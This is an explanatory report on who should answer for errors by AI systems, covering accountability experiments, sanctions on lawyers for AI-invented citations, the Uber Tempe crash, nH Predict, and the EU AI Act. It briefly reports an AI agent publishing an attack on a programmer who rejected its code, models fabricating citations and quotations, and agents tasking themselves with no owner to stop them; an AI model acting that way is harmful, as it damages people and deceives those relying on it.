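Accountability for outcomes did better in a much longer experiment. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, their method, both or neither. Over ten months, the forecasters could make and update predictions on up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Those who answered for their method were judged on whether they followed a set of guidelines for good forecasting. Those who answered only for accuracy had been trained in the same guidelines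 but were not judged on following them.

Forecasters who were held accountable for their accuracy, their method, or both were more accurate than those who weren't held accountable. Those judged on accuracy were more accurate than those judged on method, and the difference grew over the ten months. But forecasters judged on method shared knowledge that was more useful to other people. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged on method alone, and shared more useful knowledge than those judged on accuracy alone.

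Chang and colleagues argue that earlier experiments favoured process accountability partly because they were short and used tasks with a known best method. Nobody knows the best way to predict a missile test, and people who must follow approved guidelines may stick to them to avoid blame. They also admit that the comparison depends on how well the researchers design each kind of accountability, since poor guidelines would make process accountability look worse than it is.

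Checking benefits letters is mostly closer to those earlier tasks. Each letter has a correct amount, and a competent supervisor could write down how to work it out. The clerk also rarely learns which of his letters were wrong, whereas the forecasters found out how each question turned out. Process accountability therefore seems better for routine checks. But if each software update introduces new kinds of mistakes, a fixed checklist will slowly go out of date, and the office will need to look at results to notice. Having the clerk explain why he approved a bad letter may also help his colleagues learn what to look for.

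### From the laboratory to the office

No one in these experiments stood to lose a job. Participants risked at most an awkward conversation or a slightly smaller payment, and in the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues the promised questioning never took place. Losing several months' wages is more frightening, so a real threat might change behaviour more than these experiments suggest. It might also have unwanted effects. Liu and Wu mention the concern that doctors who carry most of the liability will become defensive, which could mean rejecting good advice because rejecting it is easier to justify.

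The experiments also lasted only a single session, apart from the forecasting tournament, in which nobody was checking an AI system. Wilkins notes that researchers don't know how long the effects of accountability last. A student who expects an interview in half an hour has a good reason to concentrate until then, but a clerk who has worked under the threat of being fired for two years, and has never seen it happen to anybody, may hardly think about it.

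The manager relies on the threat of firing the clerk, but most of the evidence in his favour concerns a different part of accountability. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick improved students' checking by requiring them to justify what they had done, which the manager rarely asks of the clerk. Their result better supports meeting the clerk once a week to go through ten of the letters he approved.

Even this might achieve little with clerks who already care about their work, if they resemble the pilots. The measures that most clearly changed how experienced or indifferent reviewers behaved gave them some idea of where to look: a warning that the scores might be wrong, a reminder when two diagnoses differed, or a bonus for the pictures that confused the AI. Accountability could still help, because a clerk who knows where to look may also need a reason to look. No experiment here tested a specific warning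 with and without a serious penalty.

The benefits office could run a version of that experiment itself. It could plant errors in the drafts, as Yin and colleagues propose, and randomly assign some clerks to explain their approvals each week and others to receive a list of the software's common mistakes. After a few months, it would know how many more errors clerks caught under each measure and how many correct letters they sent back.

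## What happens when individuals are punished for AI errors?

A lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases can lose her career, a risk nobody in those experiments faced. A judge can fine her, make her pay the other side's costs, refer her to the body that licenses her, and name her in a public decision that future clients can find. Checking is also easier for her than for the clerk in the benefits office, because she knows the law and can find out in a few minutes whether a case exists. If the threat of punishment can get anyone to check an AI system's work, it should get her to do it.

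### Lawyers and invented citations

The first widely known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, records that the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and handed in what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith, largely because they had "doubled down" instead of correcting the mistake.

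The story went around the world, and Willison wrote at the time that it would probably stop a lot of lawyers from doing the same thing. Two years later he called that assumption naive. Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions by the end of 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States. Among the American entries involving a lawyer, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far.

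The penalties vary widely. The table shows four American cases from Vaquill's account, with what the court faulted the lawyer for besides the fake citations.

| Case | What made it worse | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, 2023 | He found the problem before a hearing, kept quiet and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, 2025–26 | The fake cases disappeared from the brief, but the legal claims they had supported stayed in | $110,204 |
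| *Fletcher v. Experian*, 2026 | The lawyer was less than forthcoming with the court | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, 2026 | The lawyers corrected the brief without disclosing that they had used AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |

Some other courts have gone further, and some have done almost nothing. In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years. UA.NEWS's *The ECHR has barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants* reports that a quick search of the court's own database would have exposed many of her errors. In Canada, 77 per cent of the cases in one review ended in a warning or no recorded sanction, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). Most of those cases involved people representing themselves, whom judges may be reluctant to punish.

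For an American lawyer, the expected fine is small. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted, 158 recorded a payment, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. Suppose that one brief in ten with an invented case ends up in the database. The typical payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it is then

1/10 × 158/587 × $3,000 ≈ $80,

which is less than many lawyers would charge for the time it takes to check a brief properly. The one in ten is a guess, and the calculation leaves out the rare enormous awards and the damage to the lawyer's reputation, which probably worries her more than the money. But it shows why the threat may be weaker than the headlines suggest. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* makes a similar point about inconsistency: lawyers who think that the worst outcome is a slap on the wrist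 may gamble.

A few lawyers have kept submitting false citations even under immediate threat of punishment. In a trademark case in New York, defence counsel filed a brief in June 2025 in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. The judge ordered him to explain himself, and his reply contained another false citation. She warned him that using new technology did not excuse him from checking his cases, but he then filed another brief that cited a fake case. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that he had put his original brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost without a decision on the merits. In October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 towards the other side's fees and costs.

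By then he had every reason to be careful, and he did some checking, but he used software to do it. Fear seems to have made him want the brief checked, but not to have led him to open a law report. The judge's penalty also harmed the client most, even though the client was in no position to look up the citations.

### Why a rising count does not show that sanctions fail

It is tempting to look at the database and conclude that punishing lawyers hasn't worked. The figures can't show this, because the number of recorded cases depends on several things that have changed at once:

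recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an invented citation × share that somebody notices × share that reach the database.

Sanctions are meant to reduce the second of these quantities, but changes in the others can hide their effect. In a hypothetical year, lawyers and litigants make 100,000 AI-assisted filings, 2 per cent contain an invented case, and somebody notices 5 per cent of those. If every filing somebody notices reaches the database, it gains 100 entries. Some years later there are a million such filings. Fear of sanctions has cut the share with an invented case to 1 per cent, but judges and opposing lawyers have learned what to look for and now notice 10 per cent of those. The database gains 1,000 entries that year, ten times as many, even though the share of filings with an invented case has halved.

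These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones. Use of AI has clearly grown since 2023, and so has the effort to find its mistakes. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. Early counts also missed many cases. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American legal blog, described 11 recent cases and said they were probably a small fraction of the total, because most American litigation takes place in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely appear in the commercial database used for the search. Counts also differ in what they include. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reaches a hundred British cases by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

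The software has also changed. Researchers at Princeton CITP gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the citations they produced. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-4o models were much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 was a significant step backwards, inventing 6.57 per cent of its citations. Newer models also cite more cases, including more obscure ones that take longer to verify. A lawyer who checks as carefully as she did in 2023 may therefore let more fake cases through, because the model gives her more citations to check.

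About 59 per cent of the American entries involve people representing themselves. They can lose their case or have to pay costs, but they have no licence to lose, so their mistakes tell us little about professional discipline. Most lawyers who get caught work alone or in small practices, which made up 90 per cent of the law firms analysed in Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*. A lawyer working alone has no colleague to check her citations. But large firms may also correct their mistakes before a judge writes about them, so their smaller share doesn't prove that their lawyers check better.

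None of this shows that sanctions do work. A better test would draw a random sample of filings every year, check every citation in them, and compare courts that punish heavily with courts that merely warn. Until somebody does this, we can conclude from the count only that many professionals still don't make a simple check after three years of fines, suspensions and embarrassing headlines. We don't know how many more there would have been without the punishment.

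### The reporter at Ars Technica

A journalist's mistakes are easier for the public to see. On Friday 13 February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about an AI agent that had published an attack on a programmer, Scott Shambaugh, after he rejected code it had submitted. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog, but 404 Media found that they weren't there. Shambaugh added a note saying that he had neither written nor said them, and that he had not spoken to Ars Technica.

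Benj Edwards, Ars Technica's senior AI reporter, who co-wrote the article, took responsibility on Bluesky. According to Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes*, he had been ill with flu, tried to get material from the blog with Anthropic's Claude and then ChatGPT, and didn't check the resulting quotations against the original. On 15 February, the site replaced the article with a retraction. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the episode a serious failure that broke the newsroom's written policy, and said a review of recent work had found no other examples. The publisher then dismissed Edwards. Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* was the first to report the dismissal. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, neither he nor the publisher immediately responded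 to its questions.

The threat of being fired did not prevent the mistake, although Edwards was held accountable afterwards, as the manager would want. His name was on the article, he accepted the blame, and he lost his job within weeks. He made the mistake even though he wrote about AI for a living, knew that language models make things up, and worked under a policy meant to prevent it. Shambaugh could see at once that the quotations were wrong because he knew what he had written. If the article had misquoted a dead author or a long government report, the errors might still be online.

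The AI policy that Ars Technica later published lets reporters use approved tools for research, including navigating large amounts of material, summarising background documents and searching datasets. One critic argued that this makes the employer as responsible as the reporter it sacked. Language models often get details subtly wrong when they summarise, so a company that lets staff use them for this can't blame a resulting mistake entirely on the person who trusted the summary.

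The usual reply is that professionals have always worked with fallible sources. Reporters deal with press officers who mislead them and witnesses who misremember, but nobody blames an editor for a false story merely because she let the reporter phone a press officer. Courts take this view of lawyers. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The lawyer in that case had used a research tool from Westlaw, one of the largest legal publishers. The warning is reasonable. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialist legal research tools produced false information at rates of 17 to 33 per cent.

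The strength of this reply depends on how much work the check takes. Edwards could have checked his quotations by opening one blog post and searching for each sentence, and software could have done it for him. According to the editor's note, he also broke the existing policy, so it would be unfair to accuse his employer of approving what he did. The criticism is stronger for the uses that the later policy allows. If a reporter asks an approved tool to summarise 5,000 pages, she can check that everything in the summary is true, but she can't find out whether it left out the most important page without reading all 5,000. If her employer permits this use to save time and then sacks her for the omission, it is punishing her for saving time in the way it allowed.

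Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer with even less excuse than Edwards. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that quotations in his brief did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 personally and spared the firm. It seems fair to treat him more harshly than an employer that had made some effort. But training and the fear of sanctions were not enough to make him go back and read the cases.

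### The moral crumple zone

A crumple zone is the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest person protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame. She objects that people hold the operator responsible in proportion to how visible he is rather than how much he controlled, though she does not claim that he is always innocent.

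The best-known test of the idea is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if something went wrong. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the last seconds from the crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

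| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The driver looked down |
| 5.6 | The system first detected Herzberg, then classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 | The system first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 | The system gave the driver her first warning |
| 0.02 | The driver took the wheel |

The warning left the driver about as much time as a person needs to react, but her job was to watch the road whether or not the car warned her. She is therefore not a perfect example of a moral crumple zone. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to hit her less hard.

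The investigators also faulted the company. It had assessed the risks of its tests badly and had no adequate way to deal with drivers who became complacent. It had cameras inside its cars but rarely used the recordings to check whether drivers were paying attention. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. The driver had to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, because touching either would switch the system off. At the time of the crash, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, leaving her with nothing to do. The NTSB treated the company's poor safety culture as a contributing cause, along with weak state oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

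In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver, the only person convicted, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Chiodo and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that Uber escaped all legal liability, because the company reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death.

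The Tempe case therefore supports part of Elish's argument. The driver was at fault, not a helpless victim. But the people who removed the second operator and left the recordings unwatched had made it much more likely that some driver would stop paying attention. Sacking this driver would have left the next one with the same dull job and the same late warning. The company's legal liability is a separate question, but punishing the driver could not have corrected most of the problems the investigators found.

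Chiodo and colleagues call this scapegoating. To help spot it, they list five places where an arrangement with a human in the loop can fail: the AI system, the workflow around it, the screen or controls that connect it to the person, the person, and outside pressures such as bad laws. Tempe had failures in all five. They also distinguish arrangements by what the person can do. The driver could only stop the car or take over from it, and could not influence how the system interpreted its sensor data. They call this "trivial monitoring", which refers to the person's influence on the computation, not the importance of the job. In their view, the law should account for such limits before assigning blame.

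The benefits clerk is in a similar position if he can only approve or reject a finished draft. If he can instead question the software at every stage and tell it which payslip to use, he has more chances to prevent a mistake. But if a wrong letter still goes out, it will be harder to say whether the error came from him, the software or their exchange. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the arrangements that give people the most influence unavoidably make responsibility hardest to assign. If they are right, an office that cares mostly about knowing whom to blame will tend to choose the arrangement in which the person can do least. Their argument is theoretical, and they haven't measured how often organisations do this, but it fits the popularity of the sign-off.

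People can also be blamed before anyone knows what happened. When two men allegedly got firearms past AI-powered scanners at the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025, the first suggestion was that the guards who searched flagged spectators had made a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues point out that the guards may have been searching many harmless spectators because of false alarms, and that people in this position get tired and stop believing the machine. A supervisor who sacked the guards without looking at the false alarm rate would probably have had the same problem with their replacements.

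### Punishing people for disagreeing with the software

Everyone discussed so far got in trouble after trusting a machine too much, but staff in some workplaces have reportedly had more to fear from trusting it too little.

The best-documented allegation concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care, such as rehabilitation in a nursing home, an older patient will need after leaving hospital. It does this by comparing the patient with records of earlier patients. NaviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group, used it for people in Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run versions of the American public health insurance for older and disabled people.

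In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported, citing internal documents and interviews with former employees, that NaviHealth managers had set the staff who handled these cases a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the length the tool predicted. The company later tightened this to 1 per cent. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. If the 1 per cent limit applied to a single 20-day stay, it would allow a difference of less than five hours.

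UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides who gets care. It says nH Predict is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Families of patients sued the company in federal court in Minnesota that same month, alleging that it had used the tool in place of doctors' judgment and cut off care that patients needed. In February 2025, a judge dismissed several of their claims but let them pursue the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

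The lawsuit's most quoted figure, an error rate of 90 per cent, is weak evidence of how often the tool is wrong overall. The families base it on appeals against refusals, which patients won about nine times out of ten. Very few patients appeal, and those who do are likely to have unusually strong cases.

If STAT's account of the target is right, the threat of dismissal discouraged staff from correcting the tool's errors, which is usually why a reviewer is there. The clerk in the benefits office risks his job by approving a bad letter, but a NaviHealth employee would have risked hers by overriding a bad prediction. She would have been safe if she always agreed with the tool. A harsher penalty would therefore have led staff to correct fewer errors. An outsider who saw a professional reviewing every case might still have assumed that the patients were protected.

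A manager can set a target like this without bad intentions. She may believe that the tool is more consistent than the staff and that most overrides are mistakes, which is sometimes true. To find out, she would have to check a sample of the disagreements to see who was right. The manager of the benefits office could create the same problem without meaning to if he started asking why some clerks sent back so many letters, because clerks who noticed would send back fewer.

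### How observers judge the person in the loop

Managers, judges and newspaper readers usually learn about a decision after it has gone wrong, without having used the system themselves. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) tested whether people assign responsibility differently when they watch someone else use an automated system than when they use it themselves. In each pair of participants, an actor made decisions with the system's help while an observer only watched. Some pairs had a more capable system and others had a less capable one.

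Douer and Meyer judged whether anyone was being unfair using a measure of causal responsibility from their earlier paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). The measure runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in the final result that remains unexplained once you know everything the automated system did. The clerk scores 0 if he approves every draft unread, because the letters then depend entirely on the software, and close to 1 if he ignores the drafts and works out each payment himself. The score measures influence, so a clerk who scores 0 may still be to blame for not reading the letters.

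In the paired experiment, actors and observers mostly agreed about how capable the person and the system were and how much responsibility the person had, but they made different mistakes. Actors tended to blame bad outcomes more on the system than on their own limits, while observers gave too little weight to how good the system was when they judged the actor. Someone who sensibly relies on a system much better than herself contributes little to the result, but an observer may still hold her responsible when the system is wrong. Douer and Meyer warn that managers could make this mistake with their staff.

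It was a laboratory task in which nobody got hurt, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be after a death or a lawsuit. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* used a more serious scenario. Participants read about a crash involving a partly automated car and rated how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were, each from 0 to 100. They also rated how aware the driver would have been and whether she could have taken control successfully. They mainly blamed the driver, even for crashes she couldn't reasonably have avoided.

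Over-blaming is unfair to the person blamed, and it also affects how others use the software. If the manager dismisses a clerk for approving a letter that any sensible clerk would have approved, the other clerks learn that relying on good software won't protect them, which gives them one more reason to reject correct drafts.

### Why people keep quiet

Punishment can also lead people to hide mistakes that somebody has already found. The lawyer in *Crabill* knew about the fake cases before his hearing and said nothing. The lawyer in Brinsa's account changed the punctuation. We can't know what either was thinking, but both had something to lose by admitting the whole mistake, and not admitting it made their position worse.

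Courts have tried to reward lawyers for being honest about AI errors. In *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges wrote that they might or probably would have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had been open from the beginning. The Ninth Circuit told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to say where it came from. This is sensible, but it may not persuade a lawyer who is the only person to have noticed the error. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance of anybody else finding the fake case, silence is the safer choice unless being caught would be more than ten times as bad for her as confessing. A six-month suspension may well be that much worse than a small fine, so the courts' approach could work for her.

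It would work much less well for the benefits clerk. Suppose he realises a day later that he approved a wrong letter. In the earlier example, the office traced only one missed error in 1,000 to the clerk who had let it through, so telling his manager would raise his chance of being caught from one in 1,000 to a certainty. To make confession the better choice, the manager would have to punish concealment more than 1,000 times as severely as a confessed mistake, which he can't do if he already fires people for the mistake.

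The clerk's silence harms more people than the one applicant whose letter he could have corrected. If the software misapplied the rule on part-time wages on Monday, it is probably making the same mistake in other clerks' letters, and a single report could have led the office to stop them all. The manager will see few reported errors and may conclude that his threat is working. To hear about the mistakes, he would have to make honest reports safe, as a just culture does by treating an honest slip differently from recklessness. He could then no longer tell his colleagues that he fires anyone who signs a bad letter.

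## Why is clear accountability held to be essential, and who should carry it?

Suppose the manager of the benefits office stops firing clerks for honest mistakes. An applicant whose letter contains an error still needs someone to correct it, and the office still needs a reason to prevent the next error. The main case for accountability rests on these needs, so it would hold even if the threat of dismissal did not make any clerk a better proofreader.

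### What accountability is for

The people who could prevent an error often don't pay for it. Imagine the drafting software misreads one common type of payslip, and the resulting letters cost 500 applicants a year £100 each in late fees and bank charges. The developer offers a version without the fault for an extra £20,000 a year. Applicants would save £50,000 a year, but the office would save nothing, so it has no financial reason to buy the better version. If the office had to compensate everyone it harmed, buying the better version would save it £30,000 a year.

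This works only if the office hears about the harm. If one applicant in five realises what went wrong and complains, compensation costs £10,000 a year and the office is better off keeping the faulty version. To restore the incentive, someone would have to make the office look for the 400 people who didn't complain whenever one complaint reveals a fault.

People who have suffered harm also need an explanation and a remedy. A viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM points out that they first need to know that an automated system was involved, then whom to contact and what happened in their case. If the organisation won't help, they need a right to sue, which would also let them demand evidence about how the system works. The article argues that better technology can't remove this need, because some of what these systems predict is partly random, so some errors will always remain. Even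 if only one letter in 100,000 is bad, the applicant who receives it still needs a remedy.

Someone must also have the authority to switch the system off. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), people who govern AI inside companies described their fear of agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear owner to stop them, especially agents that can make irreversible changes. An owner can help here even if they aren't good at spotting errors. When 120 people ring the benefits office on a Monday about part-time wages, a person with clear authority can stop the letters by lunchtime. If nobody is sure whose decision it is, the letters will probably keep going out while staff work out who can stop them.

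Finally, accountability makes it harder to blame the software. An article in Communications of the ACM gives the example of grocery shops serving Muslim East African immigrants, which an algorithm flagged for fraud because their customers pooled money for large purchases. Someone chose what would count as suspicious and could have asked how these customers shopped, even if a developer can call the result a statistical error and an unavoidable part of progress. The article objects to blaming the system mainly because doing so moves the duty to fix the problem away from the people best able to fix it.

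### Accountability sinks and the responsibility gap

Organisations could avoid blame in this way long before they had AI. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), former bank analyst Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which an organisation hands a decision to a rule or procedure, so that the person who delivers the decision didn't make it and can't change it. For example, a passenger who loses her seat on an overbooked flight can complain to the gate agent, but the agent is only applying the airline's policy, and the complaint never reaches whoever wrote that policy.

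In one of Davies's examples, 440 squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1999 without the right papers. The Dutch authorities ordered them destroyed, and staff of the airline KLM put them through an industrial shredder. It is hard to imagine one person deciding to do this if they were free to choose and expected to have to explain their choice.

Accountability sinks such as fixed rules can be useful. Without such rules, an office couldn't handle thousands of applications, and the applicants who complained the loudest might get the most money. But software is a particularly effective sink, because an employee can truthfully say she doesn't know why it produced its answer.

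The manager of the benefits office can't solve this problem by having a named clerk sign every letter. The signature gives the applicant somebody to complain about, but it doesn't help the complaint reach anyone who can repair the software or lower the daily target. If the manager sacks the clerk and closes the file, the complaint will never reach them. An accountability sink leaves nobody to blame and a moral crumple zone puts the blame on the nearest person, but either way the next applicant gets the same wrong letter.

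Philosophers have raised a different worry, that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. In a 2004 paper, Andreas Matthias starts from the ordinary view that we can hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they knew enough about how it would behave and had enough control over it. A programmer writes the rules of a conventional program and can, at least in principle, foresee what it will do. But a learning machine develops its own behaviour from experience, and neither its maker nor its operator can predict all of it. Nobody then meets the usual conditions, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

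Matthias's argument works better for blame than for accountability. The office can't predict which letters the software will get wrong, but it can predict that some will be wrong, and it controls whether to use the software at all. In many countries, the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for injuries it causes, even if he could not have foreseen the particular bite. Similarly, the office can owe the applicant an explanation and her money even if nobody there acted maliciously or carelessly. Matthias's gap remains for punishment, because some errors will be nobody's fault, and a manager who fires someone for every wrong letter will sometimes fire a person who doesn't deserve it.

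### What each person controls

Managers don't agree on who should answer for AI errors. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that Wharton School researchers surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders in October 2026. About a quarter thought the employee using the tool should answer for a serious error, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. Around 10 per cent chose the company that sold the AI, and about as many were unsure.

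Colleagues at the same company may agree more often than strangers do. The survey can't show who is right, and the question may not have a general answer. Entrepreneur also describes a large American retailer whose employee used AI to automate emails to customers. A mistake in the employee's instructions led the system to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The story comes from an executive at a company that sells employee-monitoring software, so he has an interest in stories about careless employees. Even in his account, the employee controlled only the instructions, and somebody else presumably decided that one person could email 18,000 customers without first testing the system on a small group.

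A better way to assign accountability is to ask what each person could have done. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) says that a responsible person or organisation needs enough power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and fixing problems. The table applies these conditions to the benefits office.

| Who | What they control | What they can fairly answer for |
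|---|---|---|
| Reviewer (the clerk) | The care he takes over checks he has the time and information to make; whether he reports faults | Skipping a feasible check; hiding an error |
| Manager | Daily targets, staffing, and how he treats clerks who reject drafts | A workload that makes checking impossible; ignoring reports |
| Deployer (the office) | Whether to use the system, for which letters, and with what testing and complaints process | The letters themselves, to the applicants who receive them |
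| Developer | Training, testing, updates, warnings, and what the reviewer's screen can show | Faults it could have found; misleading claims about accuracy |

A single wrong letter may involve all four. Suppose the developer tested the software on tidy payslips, the office didn't test it on untidy ones, the manager set a target of 300 letters a day, and the clerk approved this one without opening the file. The applicant shouldn't have to work out how much each is to blame, particularly since the system may combine a model from one company with plug-ins and data tools from several others. She should be able to hold the office responsible for the whole error. The office can then recover money from the developer if their contract allows it, and look separately at what the manager and the clerk did.

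*Agentic Explainability at Scale* likewise describes regulators who want the organisation that deploys an agent to be responsible for it, not the company that sold it. Practitioners reply that deployers struggle to oversee every agent and every decision. That is a fair objection to regulators who expect a person to watch everything, but it is a weak excuse for deployers, because they decide how many agents to run.

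### The law in December 2026

In a small Canadian case, a deployer tried to blame its software. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, although an employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words".

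In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was less accurate than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

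The tribunal hears small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and it applied ordinary law without needing a theory of AI. But the case is a clear example of accountability working without human review. Nobody had approved the chatbot's answer, so the airline had no reviewer to blame, and the customer still got his money.

The legal position is less settled when there is a reviewer. Darapaneni and colleagues say no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person who reviews its proposals. They argue that having a reviewer doesn't shift the organisation's own legal responsibility. Under European and Indian data protection law, the organisation in charge of the data stays accountable for how it uses them, and human oversight is only one of its controls. Like the clerk, the reviewer in their example handles 300 proposals a day. They treat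 the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed, not that it worked.

#### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, but probably not software that only tidies the wording of the office's letters. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for purposes such as policing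 and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to competent, trained people and give them the authority and support they need. It must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend the system's use. These duties come close to the positive case for accountability, because they require somebody to have the power to stop the system and sometimes to exercise that power.

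As of December 2026, none of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect in August, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit, is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into regulated products, it is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

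Even when the duties apply, they may not fit the work well. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for making developers responsible for addressing automation bias while neglecting how design and context cause it. The developer of the benefits software can put a warning on the clerk's screen, but only the office can reduce his load of 300 letters. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 is naive about agents because it assumes that people can follow a system's actions as they happen and that stopping or reversing them is technically possible. The office could not, for example, recall letters that an agent had already sent.

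The Act also sets no minimum detection rate. A deployer could appoint a trained clerk with full authority to reject drafts and still not know how many errors he catches. "Necessary support" might include enough time to read the drafts, but a regulator or court would have to decide that.

#### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, concerns compensation rather than oversight. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* says that products now include software and AI, that manufacturers must disclose more evidence, and that courts may presume some facts in the injured person's favour. Without that help,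 a person harmed by a complex model could rarely prove what was wrong with it. By June, about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Under the Directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person doesn't shrink when a defect and someone else's act or omission together cause the harm. If a defective diagnostic system and a tired doctor together injure a patient, the developer can't reduce the patient's compensation by pointing out that the doctor approved the diagnosis. The developer may still try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

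The Directive would not help the benefits applicant, however, because it covers death, injury, and damage to property or private data, but not purely financial loss. It also applies only to products marketed after 8 December 2026, so older software stays under the old rules. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make it easier to prove fault in other cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The applicant would have to rely on her country's rules about public bodies, negligence or data protection, and on the office's willingness to correct its mistake.

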